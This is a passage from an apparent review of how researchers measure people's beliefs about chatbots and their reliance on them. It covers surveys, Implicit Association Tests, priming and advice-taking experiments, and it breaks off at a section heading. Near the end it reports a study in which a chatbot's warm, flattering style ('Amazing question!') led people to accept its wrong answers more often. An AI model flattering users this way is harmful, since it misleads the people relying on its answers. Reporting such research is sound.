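Ratings vary with the AI that the question names. In the 2023 surveys, people gave "robots/AIs" 67 out of 100 for thinking analytically and gave language models 58. Ladak and colleagues found wide differences among named systems. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, got the highest rating for agency, close to a chicken's. The robot dog Jennie got the highest for experience, though far below an ant's. Researchers comparing belief with behaviour should name the system that the person actually uses.

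The text that introduces a question can also affect the answers. Respondents to the 2023 surveys read a definition of AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans", which partly answers any question about intelligence. Pew Research Center used to explain that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, then ask how much people had heard about AI. When it dropped the explanation in 2026, the share who answered "a lot" barely changed, from 47% to 48%. Answers to questions about minds are probably more sensitive to introductory wording. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient led people to attribute more of a mind to it, including both thought and emotion, and had a larger effect than calling it autonomous.

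### How people think chatbots work

Some surveys ask people what they think AI does. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and published the data, which Mishra (2026) reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?*. One question asked what an AI system does when it answers. In response, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word guessing and 44% the database.

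A person who mistakenly thinks a chatbot looks facts up can sincerely say that it understands nothing and still see little reason to check its answers. Mishra worries that this belief leads people to trust chatbots more than they should. That remains a reasonable guess, because the survey did not measure trust in the same people.

The 45% is only a rough measure of what people believe, however. The four shares add up to 100%, so no one was counted as not knowing, even though 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. Many must have guessed, and a database is a sensible guess. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, so the idea that they look things up is partly true, even if they rarely retrieve an exact answer.

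The poll also asked about "hallucinations", the field's word for invented answers, and 21% took it to mean that the AI creates images in its mind. Mishra reports the result as only 51% knowing that AI can make things up, but someone can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the word.

### What people are willing to say, and when

Answers about AI are also subject to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that reflect well on oneself. In many offices, saying "it only predicts the next word" sounds well informed, while "it understands me" may sound naive. Among enthusiasts, the pressure could run the other way. Anonymous forms reduce this pressure, as does a preface saying that thoughtful people hold each of the views listed. A researcher can test for the pressure by giving the preface to a random half of the sample and checking whether the two halves answer differently.

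Recent use can also raise people's ratings. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts with its replies. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who had just worked through a task with advice labelled as ChatGPT's rated its consciousness at 24 out of 100, against 19 for those who did the ratings first, but the Bayesian analysis of the difference was inconclusive. Looking at longer-term use, Colombatto and Fleming found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Using a chatbot might lead people to see it as conscious, but people who see a mind in it may also enjoy using it more.

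An older experiment shows how much people's answers can differ within one session. Fussell and colleagues (2008) showed participants a photograph and transcripts of a health interview conducted by either a robot or a human. Some participants saw a polite interviewer and others a rude one. They summarised the interview in their own words and marked adjectives about the interviewer as true or false. Later they answered a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. Participants described the robot in the interview in strongly human terms, but in the survey they attributed hardly any human traits to robots in general.

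This looks like a small version of the gap, and it arose entirely from questions, before anyone had relied on anything. The participants may not have believed the robot had moods, since "rude" is the ordinary English word for what it did. Still, a researcher who had asked only for summaries would have reported that people humanise robots, while one who had used only the later survey would have reported that they don't. Participants who had read about the robot also tended to give it more human traits in that survey, which again suggests that the order of questions matters.

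### An illustrative set of questions

The five items below are examples for the bookkeeper and people like her. They are untested, and a researcher would need to try them on a small group first. They cover one named system as it is today and separate knowledge of rules from knowledge of feelings. Half the respondents should answer before a session with the chatbot and half afterwards, to show the effect of recent use.

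1. "In a sentence or two, what does this chatbot do to produce an answer?" This comes first, because any list of options would put ideas into people's heads.
2. "Which is closest to your view of this chatbot today? (a) It understands the expenses rules it writes about. (b) It does not understand them, but something in it does the same job. (c) It does not understand them, and nothing in it does that job. (d) I have thought about it and cannot decide. (e) I have no view."
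3. The same five options, reworded for "how a person feels when they tell it about something upsetting".
4. "While you are using this chatbot, how often do you treat it as if it understood you, whatever you believe about it?" The answers are always, often, sometimes, never and don't know.
5. "If you asked this chatbot 100 questions about travel expenses, how many would it answer correctly?" The answer gives the respondent's expected accuracy, to set beside her answer to the second item.

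## Measuring responses that people do not report

All five questions depend on the bookkeeper knowing her own view of the chatbot and reporting it honestly. But she might say that it understands nothing because that sounds well informed, or react to a warm reply before she has had time to think, as Gendler's visitors did on the glass walkway. Implicit measures, which infer an attitude or belief without asking about it, are meant for such cases.

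Psychologists use "implicit" both for measures that do not involve asking people directly and for mental processes that are automatic or unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend the first meaning because researchers can easily agree on whether a measure is direct but rarely on whether a response was automatic. Under that meaning, people may know what an implicit measure shows about them.

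### Sorting robots, humans, good and bad

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. It measures how strongly people link one pair of categories, such as robots and humans, with another, such as good and bad. People sort pictures and words by pressing one of two keys. The test is based on the assumption that people sort faster when things they associate with each other share a key.

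The table shows the version that *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) used to compare robots with humans.

| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots | Humans | 20 |
| 2 | Bad words | Good words | 20 |
| 3 | Robots and bad words | Humans and good words | 20 |
| 4 | Same as block 3 | Same as block 3 | 40 |
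| 5 | Humans | Robots | 20 |
| 6 | Humans and bad words | Robots and good words | 20 |
| 7 | Same as block 6 | Same as block 6 | 40 |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. The score comes from the four combined blocks, in which pictures and words normally alternate. Someone who responds more slowly when robots share a key with good words than with bad words gets a score that favours humans. Half the participants should do the two pairings in the opposite order, since practice with one can slow people down on the other.

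*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) introduced the usual score, the D-score. It is the difference between the average response times in two blocks, divided by the standard deviation of all the times in both blocks. Suppose the bookkeeper takes a version of the test with only four trials each in blocks 3 and 6. With robots and bad words on one key, she takes 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 milliseconds, an average of 800. With robots and good words on one key, she takes 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200, an average of 900.

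The average of all eight times is 850 milliseconds. The squared distances from that average add up to 420,000. Dividing by seven, one less than the number of trials, gives 60,000. The square root is about 245 milliseconds, so her D-score is 100 divided by 245, or 0.41.

The division adjusts for some people's times varying much more than others'. A steadier colleague might take 750, 750, 850 and 850 milliseconds with the first pairing and 850, 850, 950 and 950 with the second. The difference between the averages is again 100 milliseconds, but the standard deviation is only 76, so the colleague scores 1.32.

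In a real test the researcher does the same for blocks 4 and 7 and averages the two results, as *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences* explains. If the longer blocks gave the bookkeeper 0.29, her final score would be 0.35. Researchers also drop any response that took longer than ten seconds, and the whole record of anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since such people are usually pressing keys without doing the task.

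Scores run from −2 to 2. Diana and colleagues treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as no preference, about 0.35 as a moderate preference and about 0.65 as a strong one. On this scale, the bookkeeper would have a moderate preference for humans over robots. Greenwald and colleagues warn against drawing even that conclusion from one person's score, because the scores of people tested twice correlate at only about 0.5.

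### What the test found about robots

Diana and colleagues gave the test online to Dutch and Japanese adults, 320 of whom finished it. Each person took one version with robots and another with avatars, which were computer-drawn human figures. They also filled in a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots, with items such as "I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people". The first experiment used human faces from the participants' own country. The second, with different participants, used faces from the other country.

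On average, people favoured humans in every version. The mean D-scores were 0.26 and 0.27 against robots and 0.31 and 0.32 against avatars, and the two nationalities did not differ reliably. They did differ on the questionnaire, but not consistently. The Dutch were more negative about robots with emotions in the first experiment and about interacting with robots in the second.

Dutch participants who gave more negative answers on the questionnaire also tended to favour humans more on the robot test, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Among Japanese participants, the correlations were close to zero. Neither group showed a link between the questionnaire and the avatar test.

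The questionnaire asked about nervousness and robots' influence on society, while the test asked people to sort pictures. Measures this different could easily be unrelated in someone with a single, consistent view, so the results don't show that the Japanese participants expressed one attitude and held another. The results also don't explain why the two measures agreed somewhat in one country and not in the other.

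The preference for humans is also open to doubt. Greenwald and colleagues advise against using unfamiliar categories, because people sort them slowly and then appear to dislike them, and robots are less familiar than human faces. Critics of the test also dispute that a score of zero means no preference. For the race version, they put the neutral point half a standard deviation above zero, while Greenwald and colleagues defend zero with a meta-analysis of 36 studies. If the critics' correction also applied to robots, an average score of 0.26 would fall to about 0.10, which counts as no preference.

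### Priming

In a priming task, a picture or word (the prime) appears briefly just before the item that the person has to judge. If the prime brings something to mind, it should speed up or distort that judgment. In evaluative priming, for example, people sort words as good or bad after seeing a face, and faster sorting of the bad words suggests that they reacted negatively to the face.

Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2018), in *Model of dual anthropomorphism*, used priming to test something close to the dual-beliefs hypothesis. They thought a fast, automatic process might make people see a robot as human-like, and a slower one might then lead them to deny it. Forty Japanese students hosted a quiz game modelled on the television show *Jeopardy!*, with a robot called Robovie R2 as the contestant. An assistant in the next room controlled the robot, which always got three of its five answers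 right. For half the students, the robot raised its arms and cheered at a right answer or lowered its head at a wrong one. For the others, it replied "OK" every time.

The robot then asked each student to rate its performance from 1 to 100. This was a version of Nass's politeness test, since the student gave the rating to the robot itself. In a priming task afterwards, a picture of a robot appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by the silhouette of a person or an object. The student had half a second to say which it was. Students who automatically saw the robot as human-like should have been better at recognising the human silhouettes.

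Finally, the students filled in questionnaires about how human-like the robot was. To make half of them think harder, the researchers had told them that they would have to explain their answers afterwards. They had told the rest that their answers would be anonymous.

The results supported neither of the study's hypotheses. The researchers expected the robot's emotions to affect both the questionnaires and the priming task, and the warning about explaining answers to affect only the questionnaires. The emotional robot got a higher performance rating, 73 against 64, and students attributed more human traits to it. But the warning did not change the questionnaire answers, and neither the emotions nor the warning affected the priming task. The researchers also expected politeness to be related to the priming results but not to the questionnaires. Instead, it was unrelated to the priming results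 and related to one questionnaire, though only among students who expected to stay anonymous.

The paper's full title nevertheless says that social responses to machines are related to implicit, not explicit, anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities in things). Złotowski and colleagues reached this conclusion by reinterpreting the questionnaires afterwards. They suggested that students with no reason to think hard had reported their automatic impressions, so their questionnaires measured the implicit view.

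That might be true, but this study is poor evidence for it. Each group had 20 students, and finding a clear relation in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ. If a questionnaire can count as a measure of either kind of view depending on the result, the theory can fit almost any data. The ratings may not show politeness either, because no student rated the robot in another room, and a robot that cheers may seem to have played better.

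The researchers questioned whether their priming task measured anthropomorphism. Priming has also performed poorly in other fields. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* tested attitudes on ten topics, such as age, and found a typical effect of 0.35 standard deviations with the IAT and 0.07 with evaluative priming.

### Manners and hesitation

A more natural approach is to watch how people treat a machine. Diana and colleagues mention researchers who recorded how far people stood from a robot, and others who tested whether people left a robot out of a simple ball game. Metzgar cites a 2007 finding that people hesitate to switch off or hit a robot.

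Hesitation is easy to time but hard to interpret. Someone may pause before switching off a robot because it seems wrong to end something with a mind, because they worry about breaking expensive equipment, or because they wonder whether the experimenter really meant it. To separate these reasons, a researcher needs a comparison in which only one thing changes. For example, half the participants might switch off a robot that has just asked them not to, while the other half switch off the same robot after it has read out the weather. The robot's price could not explain a longer pause in the first group, although surprise still might.

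One advantage of these measures over reaction-time tasks is that the behaviour can matter in itself. If users can't bring themselves to close a companion app because it says goodbye sadly, that is worth knowing whatever they believe about the app.

### Explaining a chatbot's white lie

Researchers can also infer a belief from how people explain what a machine did. Lee and Hahn (2024) used this method in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* with 137 Koreans, who talked to a chatbot called Allen about a stressful event involving another person. Allen followed a script that only asked questions in one version, added advice in another, and added sympathy and encouragement in a third.

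Afterwards the participants rated how helpful the chatbot Allen's messages were. To measure explicit mind perception (seeing a mind in the chatbot and saying so), Lee and Hahn asked them to rate whether Allen could think for itself and feel pain or fear. For the implicit measure, participants saw a cartoon in which Allen receives a gift that is not the one it wanted but tells the giver it likes it, and they wrote down why Allen said this. Two raters marked whether each explanation mentioned a mental state, such as not wanting to hurt the giver's feelings, or only something like an algorithm. Eighty-three people mentioned a mental state and 54 did not.

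The two measures related differently to how helpful people found the chatbot. People who explicitly saw a mind in Allen rated it more helpful in all three versions, by between 1.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. The cartoon measure was clearly related to helpfulness only in the version with sympathy, where people whose explanations mentioned no mental state rated the messages 3.2 and those whose explanations did rated them 4.5. When Allen only asked questions, the two groups' ratings were 4.6 and 4.5.

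Lee and Hahn conclude that emotional support from a chatbot works only if users at least implicitly see a mind in it. The cartoon is weak evidence for that. In its story there was a gift that Allen wanted, so "it was being polite" may just be a sensible reading of the plot. The task was indirect, but it was hardly automatic, because people had time to choose their words. It also came after the conversation, so people who had found Allen's stock sympathy hollow may have been readier to write about algorithms. In that case, their opinion of the messages would have shaped the measure, rather than seeing a mind in Allen shaping their opinion.

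### Eyes and brains

Eye trackers record where and for how long people look, and how wide their pupils are. In a chatbot study, they could show whether someone reads the sources listed under an answer or skips to the next question. Pupils widen with both mental effort and excitement, so their width alone is weak evidence of what a person believes.

Brain scanners can show whether regions that people use to think about other minds respond to a machine. Functional magnetic resonance imaging does this by tracking blood oxygen, which changes when a region becomes more active. Metzgar lists several studies in which these regions responded differently depending on whether participants believed they were dealing with a human or a machine. In another study, from 2023, the regions responded differently to text written by a chatbot and text written by a human, even though participants couldn't tell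 which was which.

In the Princeton experiment described earlier, each person had 40 conversations in the scanner, and only the label on the partner changed. This avoids a weakness of earlier comparisons, in which the human and the machine might also have said different things. Metzgar found that people said more to partners labelled human and used the filler word "like" more with them, but talked more about mental states with partners labelled AI. Three of the twelve language measures were significant at the usual 5% level, but none would remain so after a standard correction for testing twelve.

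Different brain responses to the labels "human" and "AI" do not support the dual-beliefs hypothesis, because people's stated beliefs follow the label too. If people who deny that a chatbot has a mind held a hidden belief that it does, the regions would respond as strongly to the chatbot as to a human. Even that result would be ambiguous, since readers presumably think about a character's motives without believing that the character exists.

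### Most of these tests measure liking

A more basic problem is that most of these tests don't measure beliefs about understanding. The IAT that Diana and colleagues used measures whether people link robots with good or bad. The bookkeeper could like the chatbot while thinking it understands nothing, or dislike it because she thinks it understands too much. Her D-score might be the same whether she thought it understood nothing or too much.

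Researchers who study robots often treat attitudes towards robots as separate from beliefs about their minds. Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022), in *Diversity Training With Robots*, measured attitudes with a robot Implicit Association Test and asked separately how much of a mind people saw in robots. Their 55 participants, mostly students, wrote a story about a day in a robot's life. Writing from the robot's point of view invites people to imagine that it has one, but those who did so ended up with more negative attitudes towards robots.

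Changing the categories would help a little. A researcher could replace good and bad with words for understanding ("grasps", "realises") and words for mechanism ("calculates", "retrieves"), and replace the robots with chatbot names. A fast response would then show that the person associates chatbots with understanding, but people can associate two ideas without believing that they go together. *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite?* ("Is self-report better than implicit measures?"), a set of Italian lecture slides, gives the example of someone who knows that vaccines do not cause autism and still associates the two words. Similarly, anyone who has often read that chatbots don't understand may associate chatbots with understanding, because the sentence mentions both.

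To measure a belief, the test would have to contain a statement such as "chatbots understand what they read". Greenwald and colleagues say that researchers have had some success using short sentences as items to sort, such as ones that are plainly true or false. At the time of their paper, however, researchers had tried only simple statements about liking and wanting, such as "I like" and "I want", as category labels.

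### Are self-reports better?

Some psychologists doubt that implicit measures are worth using, even to measure liking. Corneille and Gawronski (2024) argue in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* that asking people is usually the better choice. The dispute grew largely out of research on prejudice, but it bears directly on whether researchers should use these tests to look for hidden views of AI.

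*Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarises part of their case, which rejects the claims that implicit measures are unaffected by people's wish to look good and that they reveal unconscious thoughts. The Italian slides quote some of their evidence. In one study, taking a test in public rather than in private lowered signs of anti-gay prejudice more on an IAT than on a questionnaire. People can also predict their own implicit scores, with correlations above 0.5, which would be strange if the scores came from thoughts they could not access.

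Corneille and Gawronski also deny that these measures pick up something deep and slow to change, since a single new statement can shift the scores. Researchers who want fast responses can instead ask people to answer a questionnaire quickly.

Self-reports also have advantages. Their scores are more stable over time, correlating at about 0.75 between two occasions, against about 0.5 for the better implicit measures. Across meta-analyses, self-reports correlate with behaviour at 0.40 to 0.50 and implicit measures at 0.11 to 0.36. The slides include the fair objection that researchers often know about behaviour such as condom use only because people reported it, which favours self-reports. A questionnaire can cover almost any topic, while an IAT needs two opposed categories. This last advantage matters most for AI, because researchers can ask people what exactly they think a chatbot understands.

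David Moreau replied in a letter that stability over time matters only for stable constructs. Corneille and Gawronski (2025) answer four of his points in *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’*. They agree that a measure of a passing state need not give the same result twice, but say that stability matters when researchers want to predict later behaviour, which they often do. Moreau also suggests that self-reports may miss small changes between situations. Corneille and Gawronski point to questionnaires that other researchers have validated for measuring momentary states, and know of no evidence that implicit measures do this better.

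Moreau thinks it is unfair to compare how well implicit and explicit measures predict behaviour, because implicit measures are meant to capture broad attitudes that people can't consciously access. His opponents reply that breadth is not obviously an advantage, and that the evidence does not show that people can't access these attitudes. Moreau also recommends using both kinds of measure together. His opponents object that the measures differ in so many ways that nobody could tell what a disagreement between them means. The same objection applies to Diana and colleagues' Japanese result.

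Greenwald and colleagues, who defend the IAT, accept that one score is weak evidence about one person, but argue that the test is good enough for comparing groups and that repeating it makes individual scores much more reliable. An average of eight tests taken over two years had a retest correlation of 0.89. They use "implicit" to mean indirect, so they do not regard evidence that people can predict their scores as an objection to the test.

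Defenders of implicit measures also argue that they capture something questionnaires miss. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) discusses a recent joint project on racial attitudes, which modelled implicit and explicit attitudes as separate but correlated at 0.41. Implicit attitudes added a little to the prediction of behaviour. Replication Index, which is critical of the test, objects that the model measured implicit attitudes almost entirely with two nearly identical versions of the IAT. People who are good at one will be good at the other for reasons unrelated to race. Under different assumptions the correlation rose to 0.74, though even that estimate left some room for two separate attitudes.

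Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, also considers whether the test could be useful even if it measures the same thing as a questionnaire. He finds no evidence that adding it to a questionnaire improves predictions enough to matter in practice.

The critics have the stronger case on AI. The defence rests mostly on topics such as race, where people may have learned to hide their views. People might be embarrassed to say that a chatbot understands them, but they would rarely be ashamed, and an anonymous form should remove most of the pressure to hide it.

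### When to take one anyway

An implicit measure is worth taking when the researcher wants to study an automatic response. For example, a company that wants to know whether a friendlier voice makes staff less willing to interrupt a wrong answer should count interruptions with both voices rather than ask staff whether they would interrupt.

An IAT can still help to compare large groups, such as people assigned at random to two versions of a system, if the question is about liking. It should not be used to make decisions about individual employees, or to evaluate a training course by testing only the people who take it, before and after. Greenwald and colleagues note that a person's first score tends to be more extreme than later ones, so the scores would move towards zero even if the course did nothing. Testing a second group twice without giving them the course would reveal this effect.

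Corneille and Gawronski's own alternative is a more promising way to look for a second belief about understanding. They recommend asking the same question under conditions that differ in a single respect, such as how much attention people can give it. Because the question stays the same, the difference between the answers shows what attention contributes.

Half of the bookkeeper's colleagues could judge the statement "This chatbot understands the expenses rules it writes about" without a time limit. The other half would judge it within two seconds or while remembering an eight-digit number. Both halves would also judge statements that nobody believes, such as "This chatbot has a driving licence", because people under pressure may agree with anything. If the half under pressure agreed more often about understanding but not about the licence, something like an unspoken view that the chatbot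 understands would be a reasonable explanation. They might also have misread the statement in their haste, so the researcher should check whether the people who agreed under pressure were also the ones who copied the chatbot's answers without checking them.

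## Measuring reliance in controlled experiments

The simplest way to measure how much people rely on a chatbot is to ask them, but their answers are a rough guide at best. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the advice. For this reason, researchers prefer to record what people do with advice on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

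### Answer, advice, answer again

In most of these experiments, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Psychologists developed this design to study how people use advice from other people. They call it the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is whoever makes the final decision.

Suppose a bookkeeper is asked whether a client can deduct a hotel bill. If she says no, the chatbot says yes and she changes her answer to yes, she has relied on the chatbot. If she sticks to no, she has relied on herself. But if both said yes to begin with, her final yes doesn't show whether she relied on the chatbot, because she would presumably have given it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) leaves such cases out of its measures.

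Researchers can ask for each person's answer before and after showing the chatbot's advice, so that they don't count a match as reliance when the person already knew the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the first answer, along with the AI's recommendation, to work out the best result anyone could have got by combining the two, and then measures how far short people fell.

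*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people relied on AI appropriately, accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Twenty collected answers in sequence and four showed the advice together with the question, so at least two did both. Twenty tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The review found no agreed way to score the results.

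Experiments that ask people to answer a question before they see a chatbot's advice could understate everyday reliance. People often turn to a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Committing to one first may lead them to defend it, and it gives them time to think of reasons why the chatbot might be wrong. A researcher can avoid this by showing the advice with the question and having a separate group answer without advice. Comparing the groups gives the average effect of the advice, but the researcher can't tell which people changed their minds.

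### How far people move

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the advice-taking rate, the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the AI's answer. If the bookkeeper disagrees with the chatbot about ten hotel bills and switches on seven of them, her rate is 70%.

Many questions have a number as their answer, and people can move part of the way. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

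weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the bookkeeper estimates that a client drove 100 miles for work last week. The chatbot's estimate is 160, and she settles on 145. She has raised her estimate by 45 of the 60 miles between the two, so the weight of advice is 45/60, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the chatbot's.

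The formula gives odd results when the advice is close to the first answer. If the chatbot had suggested 101 and she had settled on 103, the weight would be 3. If it had suggested exactly 100, the weight would be undefined. Averages can also mislead, because ten people who each go halfway have the same average weight, 0.5, as a group in which five ignore the advice and five copy it. Those groups would need different kinds of help, so a researcher should report the spread of the weights as well as their average.

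Neither measure reflects the quality of the advice. If the client drove 100 miles, the bookkeeper's 0.75 made her estimate 45 miles less accurate. If the client drove 160, she should have moved further.

### Two bookkeepers with the same rate

This matters even more when researchers compare people. Anna and Ben, two invented bookkeepers, each decide which expenses on a long list are deductible. Each disagrees with the chatbot on 60 expenses, and the chatbot is right about 40 of them and wrong about 20. Both switch to its answer 42 times, an advice-taking rate of 70%. But Anna switches 30 times when the chatbot is right and 12 times when it is wrong, while Ben switches 40 times when it is right and twice when it is wrong.

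Schemmer and colleagues use two ratios that separate such people. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the chatbot is right | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Switches when the chatbot is wrong | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
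| Advice-taking rate | 42/60 = 0.70 | 42/60 = 0.70 |
| Relative AI reliance | 30/40 = 0.75 | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 8/20 = 0.40 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Right final answers | 38 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Ben can nearly always tell when the chatbot is wrong, but Anna usually can't, and she would have got 40 answers right instead of 38 if she had followed it every time. Reporting only the 70% would not show any of this.

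The two ratios have to be read together, because someone who always follows the chatbot has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1 but a relative self-reliance of 0. Someone who switches on 70% of disagreements at random would score about 0.70 and 0.30, not far from Anna's 0.75 and 0.40. The example also depends on having only two possible answers, so that whenever Anna and the chatbot disagree, one of them is right. With four possible answers, both could be wrong, and neither ratio would count the case.

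Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person saw 16 reviews, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. Participants therefore switched 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time (1 − 0.72) when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the 0.72 to mean that people could often recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised.

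With highlighting, participants switched 39% of the time when the AI was right and 31% of the time when it was wrong. The increase from 30% without highlighting to 39% with it was only just statistically significant. The trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the increase, because average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it.

#### Scores that rise without better judgment

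Some researchers use a single score, the share of all cases in which the person either followed good advice or rejected bad advice. This score depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A person who follows it 80% of the time, without telling good advice from bad, follows it in 72 of the 90 cases where it is right and rejects it in 2 of the 10 where it is wrong, for a score of 74. If she follows it 90% of the time, still without telling good advice from bad, her score rises to 82.

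An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the problem in real data. When the AI's advice came with explanations, the overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on people's reliance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong advice.

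Reporting the two ratios separately avoids this problem, but the experiment must include enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would average less than one mistake in a 16-question session. Researchers therefore often make the AI wrong about half the time, as Schemmer and colleagues did. People who are good at spotting errors when half the answers are wrong may be much worse at it when errors are rare, so we can learn little from these results about how often the bookkeeper would catch an error in an ordinary week.

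### Handing over, adopting and checking

The answer-advice-answer design measures adoption, in which a person sees a suggestion and decides whether to take it, but not delegation, in which the AI acts before anyone has seen its answer. If the bookkeeper lets an AI agent submit a return she has not read, she never compares its answer with her own.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both in the same people. In their trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI systems as teammates for a match. In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question whose clues got easier, and any player, human or AI, could buzz in. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, so leaving it on meant delegating to it. In the other part, the team agreed on its own answer,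 saw both AI systems' answers with confidence scores and short explanations, and then gave a final answer.

In one match, an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" on a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked for the AI to be muted. Muting did not affect the second part of the game, where they would still see the AI's suggestions and could reject them. It is consistent to want a system's suggestions but not its unsupervised actions.

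The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting, as we would expect from people using a tool sensibly. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. However, 73% of muting decisions came later than a player who knew every question and answer in advance would have made them. Teams had to act to stop an AI, so some late decisions may reflect inattention more than trust.

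In the second part, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given 78% accuracy. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to take a correct suggestion and that wrong suggestions misled them in 1.5% of cases. But when an AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, teams missed 60.7% of these opportunities. An experiment with a single adviser would not detect this effect, because its ratios leave out every case in which the adviser and the person agree at the start.

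Two other results are closer to the bookkeeper's situation. When teams had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and that answer was right in 73% of those cases. The teams also tended to choose answers whose explanations quoted the question or repeated its words, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. This suggests that surface features influence reliance. But the experiment did not vary the explanations, and its questions were designed to be hard for both people and AI.

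People may also distinguish between consulting an AI and delegating to it before they have seen any results. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers that answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose none of the three 12% of the time when asked whom they would consult, and 38% of the time when asked whom they would allow to act for them. These choices were hypothetical, so they are closer to stated beliefs than to reliance, but a single question about whether someone "would use AI" would have hidden the difference.

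#### Checking

Someone who adopts a chatbot's answer may have checked it against another source first. A bookkeeper who looks up the rule before copying an answer has relied on the chatbot much less than one who copies it straight away, but both would have the same advice-taking rate.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly measured whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For the question of which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil, the correct version of the chatbot's answer was Colombia and the incorrect version was Venezuela. Each participant got three correct and three incorrect answers. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search or use any other source. A browser extension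 recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories.

Some participants checked the chatbot's answer on every question, and others never did. Whether people checked depended mainly on the person, including how much they trusted chatbots in general, and not on the properties of the answer. Consulting another AI source was associated with more accurate answers, but ordinary web searching was not. The researchers describe trust in chatbots as something participants had before the experiment, but they measured it after the six questions, when the chatbot's performance could already have changed it.

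Participants also knew that the extension was recording them. That probably encouraged checking, so the people who never checked are the more striking result.

The study also varied the chatbot's manner. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used one that gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening words "Amazing question!". People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. This bears on the dual-beliefs hypothesis because warmth does not make an answer more accurate, so someone using the chatbot purely as a tool should have ignored it.

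This result supports only limited conclusions. Participants did not give a first answer, so nobody knows which of them already believed the wrong answer. They also rated the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 against 5.7 for the warm one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the warm style worked by making people less certain, which does not require even a secret belief that the chatbot understands. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought it understood.

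### When the adviser keeps being wrong

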